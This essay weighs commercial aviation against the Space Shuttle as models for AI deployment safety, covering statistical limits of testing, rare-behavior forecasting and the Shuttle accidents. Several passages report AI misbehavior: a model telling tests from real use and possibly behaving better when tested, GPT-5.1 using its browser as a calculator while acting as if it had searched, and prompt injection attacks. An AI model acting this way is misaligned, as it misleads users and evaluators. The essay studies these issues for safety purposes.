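# Commercial Aviation or the Space Shuttle: Which Is the Better Model for the Safety of AI Deployment?

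## The two models and what it means to choose between them

Companies release artificial intelligence (AI) systems before anyone can fully predict how they will behave. People who argue about whether this is safe often compare AI with flight. Some pick commercial aviation, which killed many people in its early decades and became very safe as airlines, manufacturers and regulators corrected one fault after another. Others pick the Space Shuttle, the reusable spacecraft that NASA, the US space agency, flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, losing two crews. The choice matters for policy. If AI resembles aviation, it becomes safe through wide use and honest reporting. If it resembles the Shuttle, a run of successes can hide a serious fault that the people in charge may find only when it kills someone.

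### Reference classes

A reference class is the group of past cases that someone treats as similar to the present case to judge how it will go. But any case belongs to many groups, and these can have very different records.

Suppose an airline captain flies her own single-engine plane to visit her sister, and two forecasters estimate the chance of a fatal crash. One uses the record of flights commanded by US airline captains, where fatal accidents are so rare that the estimate is close to zero. The other uses the record of private flights in small planes, which in the US have about one fatal accident for every 100,000 hours flown, more than a hundred times the airline rate. Both records are accurate, and the trip belongs to both classes. A narrower class, private flights by off-duty airline captains, would fit better, but it may contain too few crashes to give a reliable rate. Choosing between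 the two classes therefore requires a view about what makes airline flights safe. The airline record is the better guide if it is mostly the captain's training, and the private-flight record is better if it is mostly the co-pilot, the second engine and the maintenance department.

The choice of comparison can greatly change a forecast about AI. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's) causes human extinction by 2070. The starting estimate ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the classes and how they were combined. Known extinction threats such as asteroids and bioterrorism lower the estimate, with a weighted average of about 0.005% over fifty years. The fate of other species after a much more intelligent one appears raises it, with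 a weighted average of nearly 7%. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that these numbers are rough and rest on many judgment calls.

A standard complaint about this kind of exercise is that it becomes "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it and the argument makes no progress. Freitas-Groff partly accepts this, but replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. The dispute between aviation and the Shuttle is open to the same complaint. The same reply applies if each side states which features of flight it thinks carry over to AI.

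### Airlines, the Shuttle and AI deployment

Airlines worldwide operate roughly 100,000 flights a day. A short or medium flight costs the airline tens of thousands of dollars, which it recovers from ticket sales. A crash can kill a few hundred people and destroy an aircraft worth $100 million or more, but the rest of the world's airliners keep flying, and many others besides the airline involved learn from the accident. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, puts the number of deaths in civilian aviation accidents since the first powered flights at about 185,000. Investigators tried to work out the cause of each accident so that manufacturers and airlines could remove it. For instance, some pilots crashed on landing because they forgot to lower the landing gear, so the industry installed warning systems.

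Since 1997, the US industry has tried to find hazards before they cause accidents. Airlines, labor groups and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, whose members agreed not to compete on safety and to share their data. Analysts now search the recordings of ordinary flights for trouble, such as runway approaches that are getting too fast. They also study near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Many of these are discovered only through confidential reporting, in which people report mistakes to a body that protects their identity and does not punish them. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. Higgins gives a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline as less than 1 in 98 million. That figure fits the years before January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington and 67 people died.

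The Shuttle flew 135 times in thirty years, about as many flights as the world's airlines start every two minutes. Estimates of the cost per launch range from about $450 million to $1.5 billion, depending on how much of the program's spending they include. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986, and Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003. Each had seven people aboard, and each loss removed a quarter of the fleet and stopped flights for more than two years. The people who could learn from a failure were mainly NASA, its contractors and the official investigators. No other operator flew Shuttles, so nobody else could encounter a fault first and warn NASA.

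An AI model, such as those behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training on huge amounts of text and many practice tasks. The provider, usually the company that trained the model, deploys it by running copies in data centers, and everyone who selects the same version gets answers computed from the same numbers. Providers replace versions often and keep several on sale. For example, *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese-language account by 赛博禅心 of OpenAI's September 2026 developer event, reports that the company added GPT-6.1 Sol, which came close to its GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price.

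One AI provider can serve a large part of humanity. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Two months earlier, CTV News carried the company's announcement of a billion active users and more than two million business customers. The number of distinct people is probably lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, which explains that signed-in users were counted by account and other visitors by browser cookie, so someone with two accounts could appear twice.

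Figures for daily use are older. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 29,000 a second, according to *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary from the United Nations University. ChatGPT was receiving as many messages every four seconds as airlines operate flights in a day. The total has very likely grown since. The weekly audience was then about 700 million, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first. More than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, so a provider that tests a model mostly in English is testing it mainly for a minority of users.

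A growing part of this use goes beyond conversation to agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as browsing, running programs or editing files, to complete a task. 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026) reports more than 35 million weekly users for two of OpenAI's agent products, ChatGPT Work and Codex. The company's personal agents, called Dots, run on GPT-6 Astra and have their own cloud computer and browser. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), they keep working while the user is away, so a user who gives a Dot a job in the evening may not see what it did until the next morning.

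Providers can limit the damage from a bad version through staged rollout and rollback. In a staged rollout, the provider gives a new version to a few users first and to more only if it behaves well. 赛博禅心 notes that Dots opened first to subscribers on two of the more expensive plans. The reason could have been caution, but it could also have been price or a shortage of computing power. In a rollback, the provider replaces a faulty version with the earlier one. It can do this for every user at once, far faster than an airline can modify a fleet, because the copies run on machines it controls. Neither tool works on a model that the developer has published for anyone to download.

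### Who uses which comparison

The security researcher Johann Rehberger cited Challenger in a December 2025 essay about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document so that an AI system reading it will carry them out. He borrowed the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance", which means the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes the core of Rehberger's argument, which is that companies let AI output trigger consequential actions even though the models do not follow instructions reliably. Because this usually goes well, the companies relax their checks or drop human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time". They take the absence of a successful attack as proof of good security.

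This argument is hard to test because it does not depend on a catastrophe having happened. A year without one could mean that the defenses were good, or that attackers had not yet tried very hard. The practical consequence, which Willison had worried about for some time, is that people may not care without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm.

In November 2025, the computer scientist Lee Pike also drew on the Challenger accident. By Pike's account, NASA dismissed its engineers' warnings, lost a crew, and only then overhauled its technology and safety culture. AI has already contributed to deaths, including that of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian struck by an Uber self-driving car in 2018, but it has had no disaster public enough to force a general rethink. Pike suggests that such a disaster might involve a medical device that fails like the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software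 errors killed or seriously injured six patients in the 1980s, or a chain of failures across connected systems such as power grids and air traffic control. Pike wants regulators to act first, partly by holding AI to the certification rules that already apply to aviation software and medical devices. Rehberger therefore uses Challenger as an example of slow drift toward an accident, while Pike treats it mainly as the shock that ended the drift. Anyone who cites the Shuttle should specify which of these they mean, because an organization that reforms after a disaster has learned from it, even though the lesson came too late for those who died.

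Writers on airline safety tend to recommend their own field's methods. Higgins, a professor of aviation, thinks today's AI industry resembles the early, dangerous years of flying because companies work on safety separately and mostly react after something has gone wrong. He proposes an AI counterpart to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, and a button in every AI product for reporting false or unsafe answers to both the company and that shared body. This reporting depends on users recognizing bad answers. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway usually knows it afterwards, but a person who asked about an unfamiliar drug may not know that the answer was wrong.

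OpenAI's position resembles the aviation argument, although the company does not base it on airlines. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of progress. On the discontinuous view, AGI arrives at a single moment, and today's weaker systems are useful mainly as practice in caution. OpenAI used to think this way, and it initially held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now takes the continuous view, on which AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe. This is the company's case for iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in steps and applying the lessons of each step to the next. The difference between the two views also explains why people disagreed so sharply about the launch of ChatGPT. Those who expected continuous progress saw a chance to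 learn, while others saw a setback for safety.

OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has a commercial reason to believe that release helps safety. But it concedes in its document that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also expects that some future models may be too risky for general release, and it might limit those to trusted users.

### Six features

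How far either flight record applies to AI depends on the number of trials, the cost of each, whether the trials are independent, whether people survive a failure, whether they can reverse it, and how well they report it.

A trial is one use of a system that could have failed, such as a flight, a conversation or an agent's task. Many trials bring rare faults to light, and AI deployment has far more of them than aviation if each conversation or task counts as one. But if the thing that can fail is a new version, with whatever faults its training left in it, then each release is a trial, and the leading companies together run perhaps a few dozen a year. Whether someone counts conversations or releases can therefore affect whether they choose commercial aviation or the Shuttle as the model.

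The choice of unit also determines how much a trial costs. A single chat message often costs the provider less than a cent, while training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If trials are cheap, an operator can stop, investigate and try again. An operator who has already paid for an expensive launch loses more from every delay, and so has a reason to treat an ambiguous warning as acceptable.

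Survivability means whether anyone is left after a failure to apply its lesson. Aviation continued through more than 89,000 accidents by Higgins's count, though passengers often died, and the Shuttle program resumed after both of its losses. In a one-shot problem, a sufficiently bad failure leaves no chance to try again. Extinction, which Freitas-Groff's estimates concern, is the extreme case, and neither aviation nor the Shuttle program ever faced anything like it. OpenAI lists risks ranging from harm to one person to an irrecoverable loss for humanity, which suggests that a single answer may not fit all of AI.

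Some decisions can't be fully reversed, even when everyone survives them. An airliner with a failing engine can often divert to another airport, but nobody could shut down the Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters once they were burning, so the crew had to ride them for two minutes. Rolling back an AI deployment restores the old model but doesn't undo what the faulty one has already done. This matters much more if the faulty model was an agent that sent emails or deleted files than if it wrote a clumsy poem.

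How much anyone learns from these trials depends on the quality of reporting. Nobody can overlook a crashed airliner, but near misses reach analysts only if someone notices them and feels safe reporting them. Someone with authority then has to act on the reports. Failure to do so contributed to the loss of Challenger, since NASA's engineers had warned about the part that destroyed it. An AI provider can in principle record every conversation it handles, giving it a more complete record than any airline has, but a record of a wrong answer helps only if someone recognizes the answer as wrong.

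Independence is the easiest of the six to overlook. Trials are independent when a failure in one does not make a failure in another more likely. Two airline flights usually have different crews, weather and maintenance histories, though aircraft of the same type share a design. The Shuttles also shared a design, including the booster joint that failed on Challenger. Copies of an AI model share everything that training put into them, so one fault can cause many failures, which is known as common-cause failure. An attacker who finds a prompt that defeats one copy can try it on all the others the same day. A billion conversations with one model may therefore amount to far fewer than a billion independent tests.

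## What a record of safe trials can prove

When Challenger took off in January 1986, the Shuttle had completed 24 flights without losing a crew. Those flights were evidence of safety, but a short run of successes can't rule out a high risk. A simple statistical formula gives how high the risk could still be.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every trial of a system fails with the same probability p, and that the trials are independent. One trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, so n trials in a row all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a long clean record becomes. To find the largest p that still fits the record reasonably well, set this probability to 5%:

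(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, n trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons, who may have done many operations without seeing a particular disaster. It advises using the rule when n is above 30. For shorter records, the exact equation gives a slightly lower bound.

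| Record | Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuttle flights before Challenger | 24 | about 12% |
| Shuttle flights between the two losses | 87 | about 3.4% |
| Test conversations with an AI model | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| A year of airline flights, if none had a fatal crash | 36.5 million | about 1 in 12 million |

Airlines have fatal crashes in most years, which raises the numerator. With five crashes in the year, for example, the 3 becomes about 10.5 and the bound becomes about 1 in 3.5 million flights, which is still roughly 100,000 times lower than the bound from the Shuttle's 87 clean flights. NASA would have needed 3,000 flights without a loss to bring the Shuttle's bound down to 1 in 1,000, which would have taken more than 650 years at the program's average pace.

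The upper bound is not an estimate of the risk. The Shuttle program lost two crews in 135 flights, or about 1.5%. A spacecraft with that risk would complete 24 flights in a row about 70% of the time and 87 about 27% of the time, so neither run of successes was surprising. A planner who cautiously took the upper bound of 12% as the actual risk would have expected about 16 losses in 135 flights. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using a deliberately high figure in further calculations can lead to bad decisions. The paper recommends drawing on everything known about the system and keeping the full range of uncertainty.

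### Four assumptions

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent, the system and conditions don't change, and people notice every failure. Each assumption can fail in a way that makes a record look better than it is.

Independence between trials matters because, without it, repeated successes may amount to one success counted many times. If a thousand copies of a simple program receive the same input, they all give the same answer, so a thousand correct answers prove no more than one. Copies of an AI model repeat each other less exactly because their answers usually involve some randomness.

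The system changes whenever someone repairs or improves it. NASA redesigned the booster joints after Challenger, so the next 87 flights tested a somewhat different vehicle from the first 24. A repair usually helps, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a software fix can introduce a new fault, and nobody can predict how bad it might be. They see no way to gain high confidence in the fix except to run the program for a long time again. They also mention the Bell telephone switches in the US, which reportedly met a target of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. An error in a software update that AT&T had installed on its long-distance switches the month before caused the outage.

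Changes in conditions are harder to spot, because the system itself looks the same. Challenger's last launch was in unusually cold weather, and earlier flights had provided little evidence of how the boosters behaved at that temperature. With AI, the conditions include what people ask for. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The rate of a given misbehavior often varied more from week to week within one version's deployment than between versions. Some of this variation may have come from OpenAI's own adjustments, such as new standing instructions to the model, rather than from changes in use.

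Moving from a test to real use also changes the conditions. The same team gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it which came from tests. It identified at least 98.9% of the records from every type of standard test, and labeled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests. A model that can tell tests from real use may behave better while someone is testing it. If so, even a very long series of tests without a failure would be weak evidence of how it behaves with users.

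Finally, a failure shows up in the record only if someone notices it. GPT-5.1, for example, habitually used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, a behavior OpenAI called "calculator hacking". A user who saw a correct sum would have had little reason to complain. If reviewers catch only a fraction q of the failures, the rule's bound rises from 3/n to 3/(qn), so catching one failure in ten makes the bound ten times higher.

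Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 responses from GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehavior and allowed for imperfect detection. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds to find, and that their audit would find any that appeared at least ten times. Under these assumptions, finding none let them rule out new kinds that occurred more often than about once in 35,000 responses. The plain rule of three would have given a bound of about once in 233,000, which is nearly seven times stronger. Their bound would be even weaker if the automated graders had missed some kind of misbehavior altogether.

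### Why testing runs out for software

Software's design faults are present from the start, unlike the wear on a turbine blade, and each one causes a failure only when certain inputs trigger it. This makes it hard to show that a program is safe enough for an airliner. Civil aviation commonly requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that this is less extreme than it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The US rule they cite excluded software faults from the figure. Certifiers instead judged software by how carefully its developers had worked, because no available method could measure so low a rate.

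Also in 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long such a measurement would take. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. The average wait for a single failure would be 1.1 million years with one copy of the program under test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

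Fixing faults during testing doesn't save enough time. In one set of data that Butler and Finelli used, programmers removed bugs from a program one by one, and the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% to below 0.1%. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the target once they had removed 23 bugs. But finding the 23rd alone would have taken about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in a military-style command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. Testing tends to expose the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less.

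Engineers often get very reliable hardware out of ordinary parts by installing several and letting the majority outvote a faulty one. This works less well for software, because separately written programs tend not to fail independently. If three programs each failed on one input in a million, and did so independently, two of them would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But some inputs are difficult for every programmer, which is partly why real programs fail together more often. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of one program, they saw far more joint failures than independence would predict.

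Testing can't settle whether programs fail independently at very low failure rates either. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. The system would most likely run for 100 years without a joint failure. Someone who then assumed independence would calculate a risk more than 300 times too low. AI companies face a similar question when they use one model to check another's work, because models trained on much the same text may miss the same errors.

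Littlewood and Strigini asked what a person should expect of a system that has run without failure for a time t₀. If the person starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that the system runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and it would need a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of running for a billion more. By the same formula, after its first 24 flights the Shuttle had an even chance of completing 24 more, and a 1 in 25 chance of failing on the next one.

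A person can justify more confidence than this only with other good evidence, such as the success of similar products, but nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Littlewood and Strigini show that even if every new product were a fair test of the same development method, n successes in n attempts would raise the expected chance of success next time only to (n + 1)/(n + 2). For an AI company that had released 20 models without a disaster, the chance that the next release causes one would be 1/22, or about 4.5%. Most people would find that too pessimistic, because the formula assumes that, before any releases, a 50% disaster rate is as plausible as a 1% rate. But anyone who gives a much lower number is relying mostly on what they believed before the 20 releases.

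Almost two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by this argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They acknowledged that cheap computing had made far longer simulated tests possible. With such tests, the main doubt is whether the simulation is faithful and can detect wrong answers. They also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, beyond which no claim was credible. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can afford.

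AI deployment provides far more trials than either pair of authors had in mind. At the mid-2025 rate of 2.5 billion messages a day, ChatGPT's users sent ten billion messages every four days, which equals the number of hours between failures in Butler and Finelli's example, although a message is not equivalent to an hour of flight control. Airliners also built up most of their record in service. In both cases, this evidence arrives after release, when a failure can harm someone, so it doesn't help with the initial decision to release.

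### Forecasting rare behavior in AI models

Suppose an AI model does something dangerous once in every 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing this at least once in 10,000 test conversations is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000, or about 0.1%, so the developer would almost certainly see no failures. In a billion real conversations, the model would be expected to do it about 100 times. Ten thousand clean tests don't even rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion conversations. The developer would need about 30 million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

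In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information from a small test. A single answer is either harmful or harmless, but each prompt also has a probability of producing a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. Testers can estimate this probability even when every answer so far has been harmless. A simple count of failures omits the difference between a prompt with an elicitation probability of one in 100 and a prompt at one in a billion.

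Their forecast assumes that the most dangerous prompts follow a regular pattern. For each prompt with elicitation probability p, they compute a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of records and other extremes, suggests that these points often lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

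The risk can grow quickly as the number of prompts increases. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸), and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). A tester who stopped at 1,000 prompts would probably never see a harmful answer. But the exponent halved from 8 to 4 when the number of prompts rose tenfold. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 has a probability of 1 in 100, and the worst in 100,000 has a probability of 1 in 10.

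To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They measured how likely several Claude models were to reply with one particular sentence containing such instructions. Then they used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely that reply would be for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average miss was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve.

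The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down. But the team tested it only on sets up to about 1,000 times larger than the original sample, and going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million. The test prompts also came from the same source as the prompts the forecasts covered, whereas real users find new uses and attackers change their methods when old ones fail.

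The forecast is reliable only if the line stays straight far beyond the test data and the test includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures in deployment. If a dangerous kind appears once in 100,000 prompts, a test of 1,000 will probably contain none, and its highest scores will describe only the safer kinds. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examined what happens when these conditions don't hold. It tried the forecast on real messages marked as toxic in a public collection of chats, and measured how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

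One remedy is to change the model. The method repeatedly splits a set of prompts into a small group and a large one, forecasts the worst scores in the large group from the small one, and trains the model to make the forecast more accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic messages, the typical improvement was closer to threefold. The training still needs examples of the rare dangerous prompts, or similar ones, which is a problem if nobody has thought of those prompts yet.

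Other researchers have improved the measurements that go into the forecast. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability that a model would give one fixed sentence, because sampling thousands of answers to every prompt took too much computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance of any harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. The method alters the model's internal calculations so that the model gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the alteration. For example, an answer that the altered model is 100 times more likely to give counts as one hundredth of an answer. The method works only for someone with access to the model's internal numbers.

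The same study shows that a single attempt reveals little. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the team took only its most likely reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Ordinary rewording also changed the risk. Microsoft's Phi-4 had a 5 in a trillion chance of giving a harmful answer to one request, but about a 1.5 in 1,000 chance for a paraphrase of it. Angell and colleagues could still use their estimates for the paraphrases they measured to forecast the worst case among unseen ones, but the unseen set was only a little more than twice as large.

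*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses another pattern, the clustering of a model's failures in certain kinds of input. Testers can concentrate on those inputs and then correct for the oversampling, but they have to find the clusters first. OpenAI's approach avoids that step by replaying real conversations with an unreleased model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this becomes less informative as behaviors get rarer, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own method. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Even for a more common behavior, they once predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and saw 35.2 after release, mainly because the simulation differed from the real product.

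### How many independent trials a record contains

Trials are rarely either fully independent or exact copies of each other. Statisticians handle the cases in between with the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would give the same precision. If every pair of trials has correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always succeed or fail together, then n trials are worth

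n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average would differ from one set of trials to another. With independent trials the variance is v/n, where v is the variance of a single trial. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)r, because the errors no longer cancel out so well.

With r = 0.001, a million trials are worth about 1,000, and so are a billion, because the value levels off at 1/r as n grows. The first 10,000 trials are already worth about 900.

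A correlation of r = 0.001 between trials is large when failures are rare. Suppose a failure normally happens once in 10 million trials. Once one trial has failed, any other trial has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing too, which is 10,000 times the usual rate. Whether AI failures are this closely linked has to be measured, and the answer probably differs from one kind of failure to another.

The formula applies when someone uses one version's record to predict how another version will perform, or how the same version will perform in new conditions. If the failure rates of a company's models average 1% and typically differ from that by about 0.3 percentage points, the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations with the same version is about 0.001. A million conversations with one version would measure its own failure rate to within about 0.01 points. But they would estimate the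 average across the company's models only to within about 0.3 points, as 1,000 independent trials would, because this version may be better or worse than most.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough calculation with real models. Williams and colleagues report hateful content in 11.4 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5, 38.0 from GPT-5.1, 17.8 from GPT-5.2 and 39.0 from GPT-5.4. If these four are a fair sample of such versions, r is about 0.00007, and a million responses from one version provide about as much evidence about the series as 13,000 independent trials. Four versions are too few for a reliable estimate, and some of the spread may reflect changes in how people used ChatGPT. Still, the loss is large for a series of closely related models from one company.

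If a million clean trials have an effective sample size of 1,000, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. This bound is only a rough guide, because the chance of seeing no failures depends on how the risk is spread among versions. Suppose one version in 50 had a disastrous flaw and the others had none. A billion clean conversations could show that the current version did not have the flaw, but the next version would still have a 1 in 50 chance of having it.

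The correction does not apply when a provider wants to know the average failure rate of one fixed version under the same mix of uses. If the provider picks a million conversations at random from that version's traffic, they count as a million trials. The copies share all their faults, as aircraft of one type share theirs, but those faults are part of the rate being measured. If the failures fall mainly on a few users, an average rate of one in 10 million could still mean a rate of one in 1,000 for some of them.

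## What investigators found about the Space Shuttle

Twenty-four successful flights were too few to show that the Shuttle was as safe as an airliner. NASA had nevertheless planned for nearly that level of safety, and its schedules and budgets depended on it. The Shuttle program itself therefore used the wrong reference class, judging an experimental rocket by the standards of routine air travel.

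### A spacecraft planned as an airliner

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA first conceived of the Shuttle as a fully reusable vehicle, as reliable and versatile as a commercial airliner. President Nixon wanted to cut the agency's budget, so NASA defended the project as a way to save money. One reusable vehicle would launch all American commercial, scientific and military satellites, flying about 50 times a year. Many people in the White House budget office knew the economic studies behind this plan were too optimistic.

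Columbia first flew in April 1981. On July 4, 1982, at the end of its fourth flight, President Reagan announced that the Shuttles would be "fully operational" from the next one. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gives two reasons for the timing, neither of them technical. NASA wanted quick approval for a space station, which would have to wait while the Shuttle was still in development. Europe's Ariane rocket had also begun to compete for satellite launches, and NASA was selling Shuttle launches for less than a third of what they cost. By 1985, the Shuttle's busiest year before Challenger, the plan and the reality were far apart:

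| | NASA's plan | The Shuttle in 1985 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flights a year | 50 | 9 |
| Time to prepare a returned Shuttle | 10 working days | 67 days |
| Cost per flight, in 1971 dollars | $7.7 million | $52.9 million |

NASA was still aiming for 24 flights a year by 1989. It had also accepted a design that gave a full crew no means of escape, because it expected the Shuttle to be far safer than any earlier spacecraft.

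After Challenger, NASA stopped calling the Shuttle operational in the sense that an airliner is, but it still planned as if a Shuttle could launch on or near any chosen date. In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the widespread belief that the Shuttle was comparable to civil or military air transport "erroneous". Spaceflight was vastly more dangerous than aviation, and people had far less experience of it. They had launched just over 4,500 rockets toward orbit since 1957, and nearly all of those flew only once. In the first fifty years of aviation, manufacturers built more than a million aircraft, most of which flew repeatedly.

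Airplane designers could also raise speeds a little at a time and stop whenever something looked wrong. An orbital rocket has to reach about 17,500 miles per hour on its first flight or it falls back to Earth. AI developers are closer to the airplane designers here, since they can release a weaker model before a stronger one.

### How damage became normal

Each of the Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was built in segments, and each joint between segments was sealed by two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. Hot gas was not supposed to erode the rings, but engineers found erosion after some of the early flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts how Diane Vaughan studied the engineers' response for a 1996 book that made "normalization of deviance" a well-known term.

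The process started when engineers analyzed the first erosion, concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage, and let the Shuttle fly again. This decision looked reasonable, but it set a precedent. They took the next erosion as evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted, and when worse damage came, they widened the range they considered normal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compares this body of accepted experience to an elastic waistband.

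In January 1985 a Shuttle launched after three exceptionally cold nights on the pad. Gas burned past the first O-ring in a joint and reached the second, so the joint had nearly failed. Engineers realized they needed to test how cold affected the rings, but the work got low priority because the second ring was undamaged and such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida. The cold returned a year later, and on the evening before Challenger's launch, the engineers who were worried about it had no test data to support them. The presidential commission on the accident, led by William Rogers, found that NASA had made its contractor prove that the launch was unsafe, when it should have demanded proof that the launch was safe.

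The problem with foam developed in much the same way. Insulating foam covered the Shuttle's external tank because the fuel inside was so cold that ice would otherwise form on the outside, break off and damage the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew. The design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, because the tiles that protected the orbiter from the heat of re-entry were so soft that a thumbnail could mark them. On the first flight, debris damaged so many tiles that workers had to replace more than 300.

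In 1983 a 19-by-12-inch piece of foam came off the bipod ramp, a hand-formed part near the front attachment between the tank and the orbiter. NASA recorded an "in-flight anomaly", which meant someone had to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers closed the anomaly once workers had repaired the orbiter. The paperwork for the next flight did not mention any fix for what had made the foam come off.

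A stronger warning came in December 1988, when debris from the nose of a booster knocked a tile off Atlantis. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminum plate. The mission's commander, Robert Gibson, later told investigators that hot gas might otherwise have burned through. In 1992 a larger piece of bipod foam caused the largest area of tile damage in the program's history. One NASA office called this an accepted risk, while another said it was not a safety issue. Two more pieces came off the bipod ramp in 1992 and 1994, and nobody noticed until the investigators had NASA review its old images a decade later.

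In October 2002 a piece from the ramp struck one of Atlantis's boosters. This time, managers rejected a recommendation to record this as an anomaly. They asked the tank's engineers for an explanation by early December, then postponed the deadline until after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's last.

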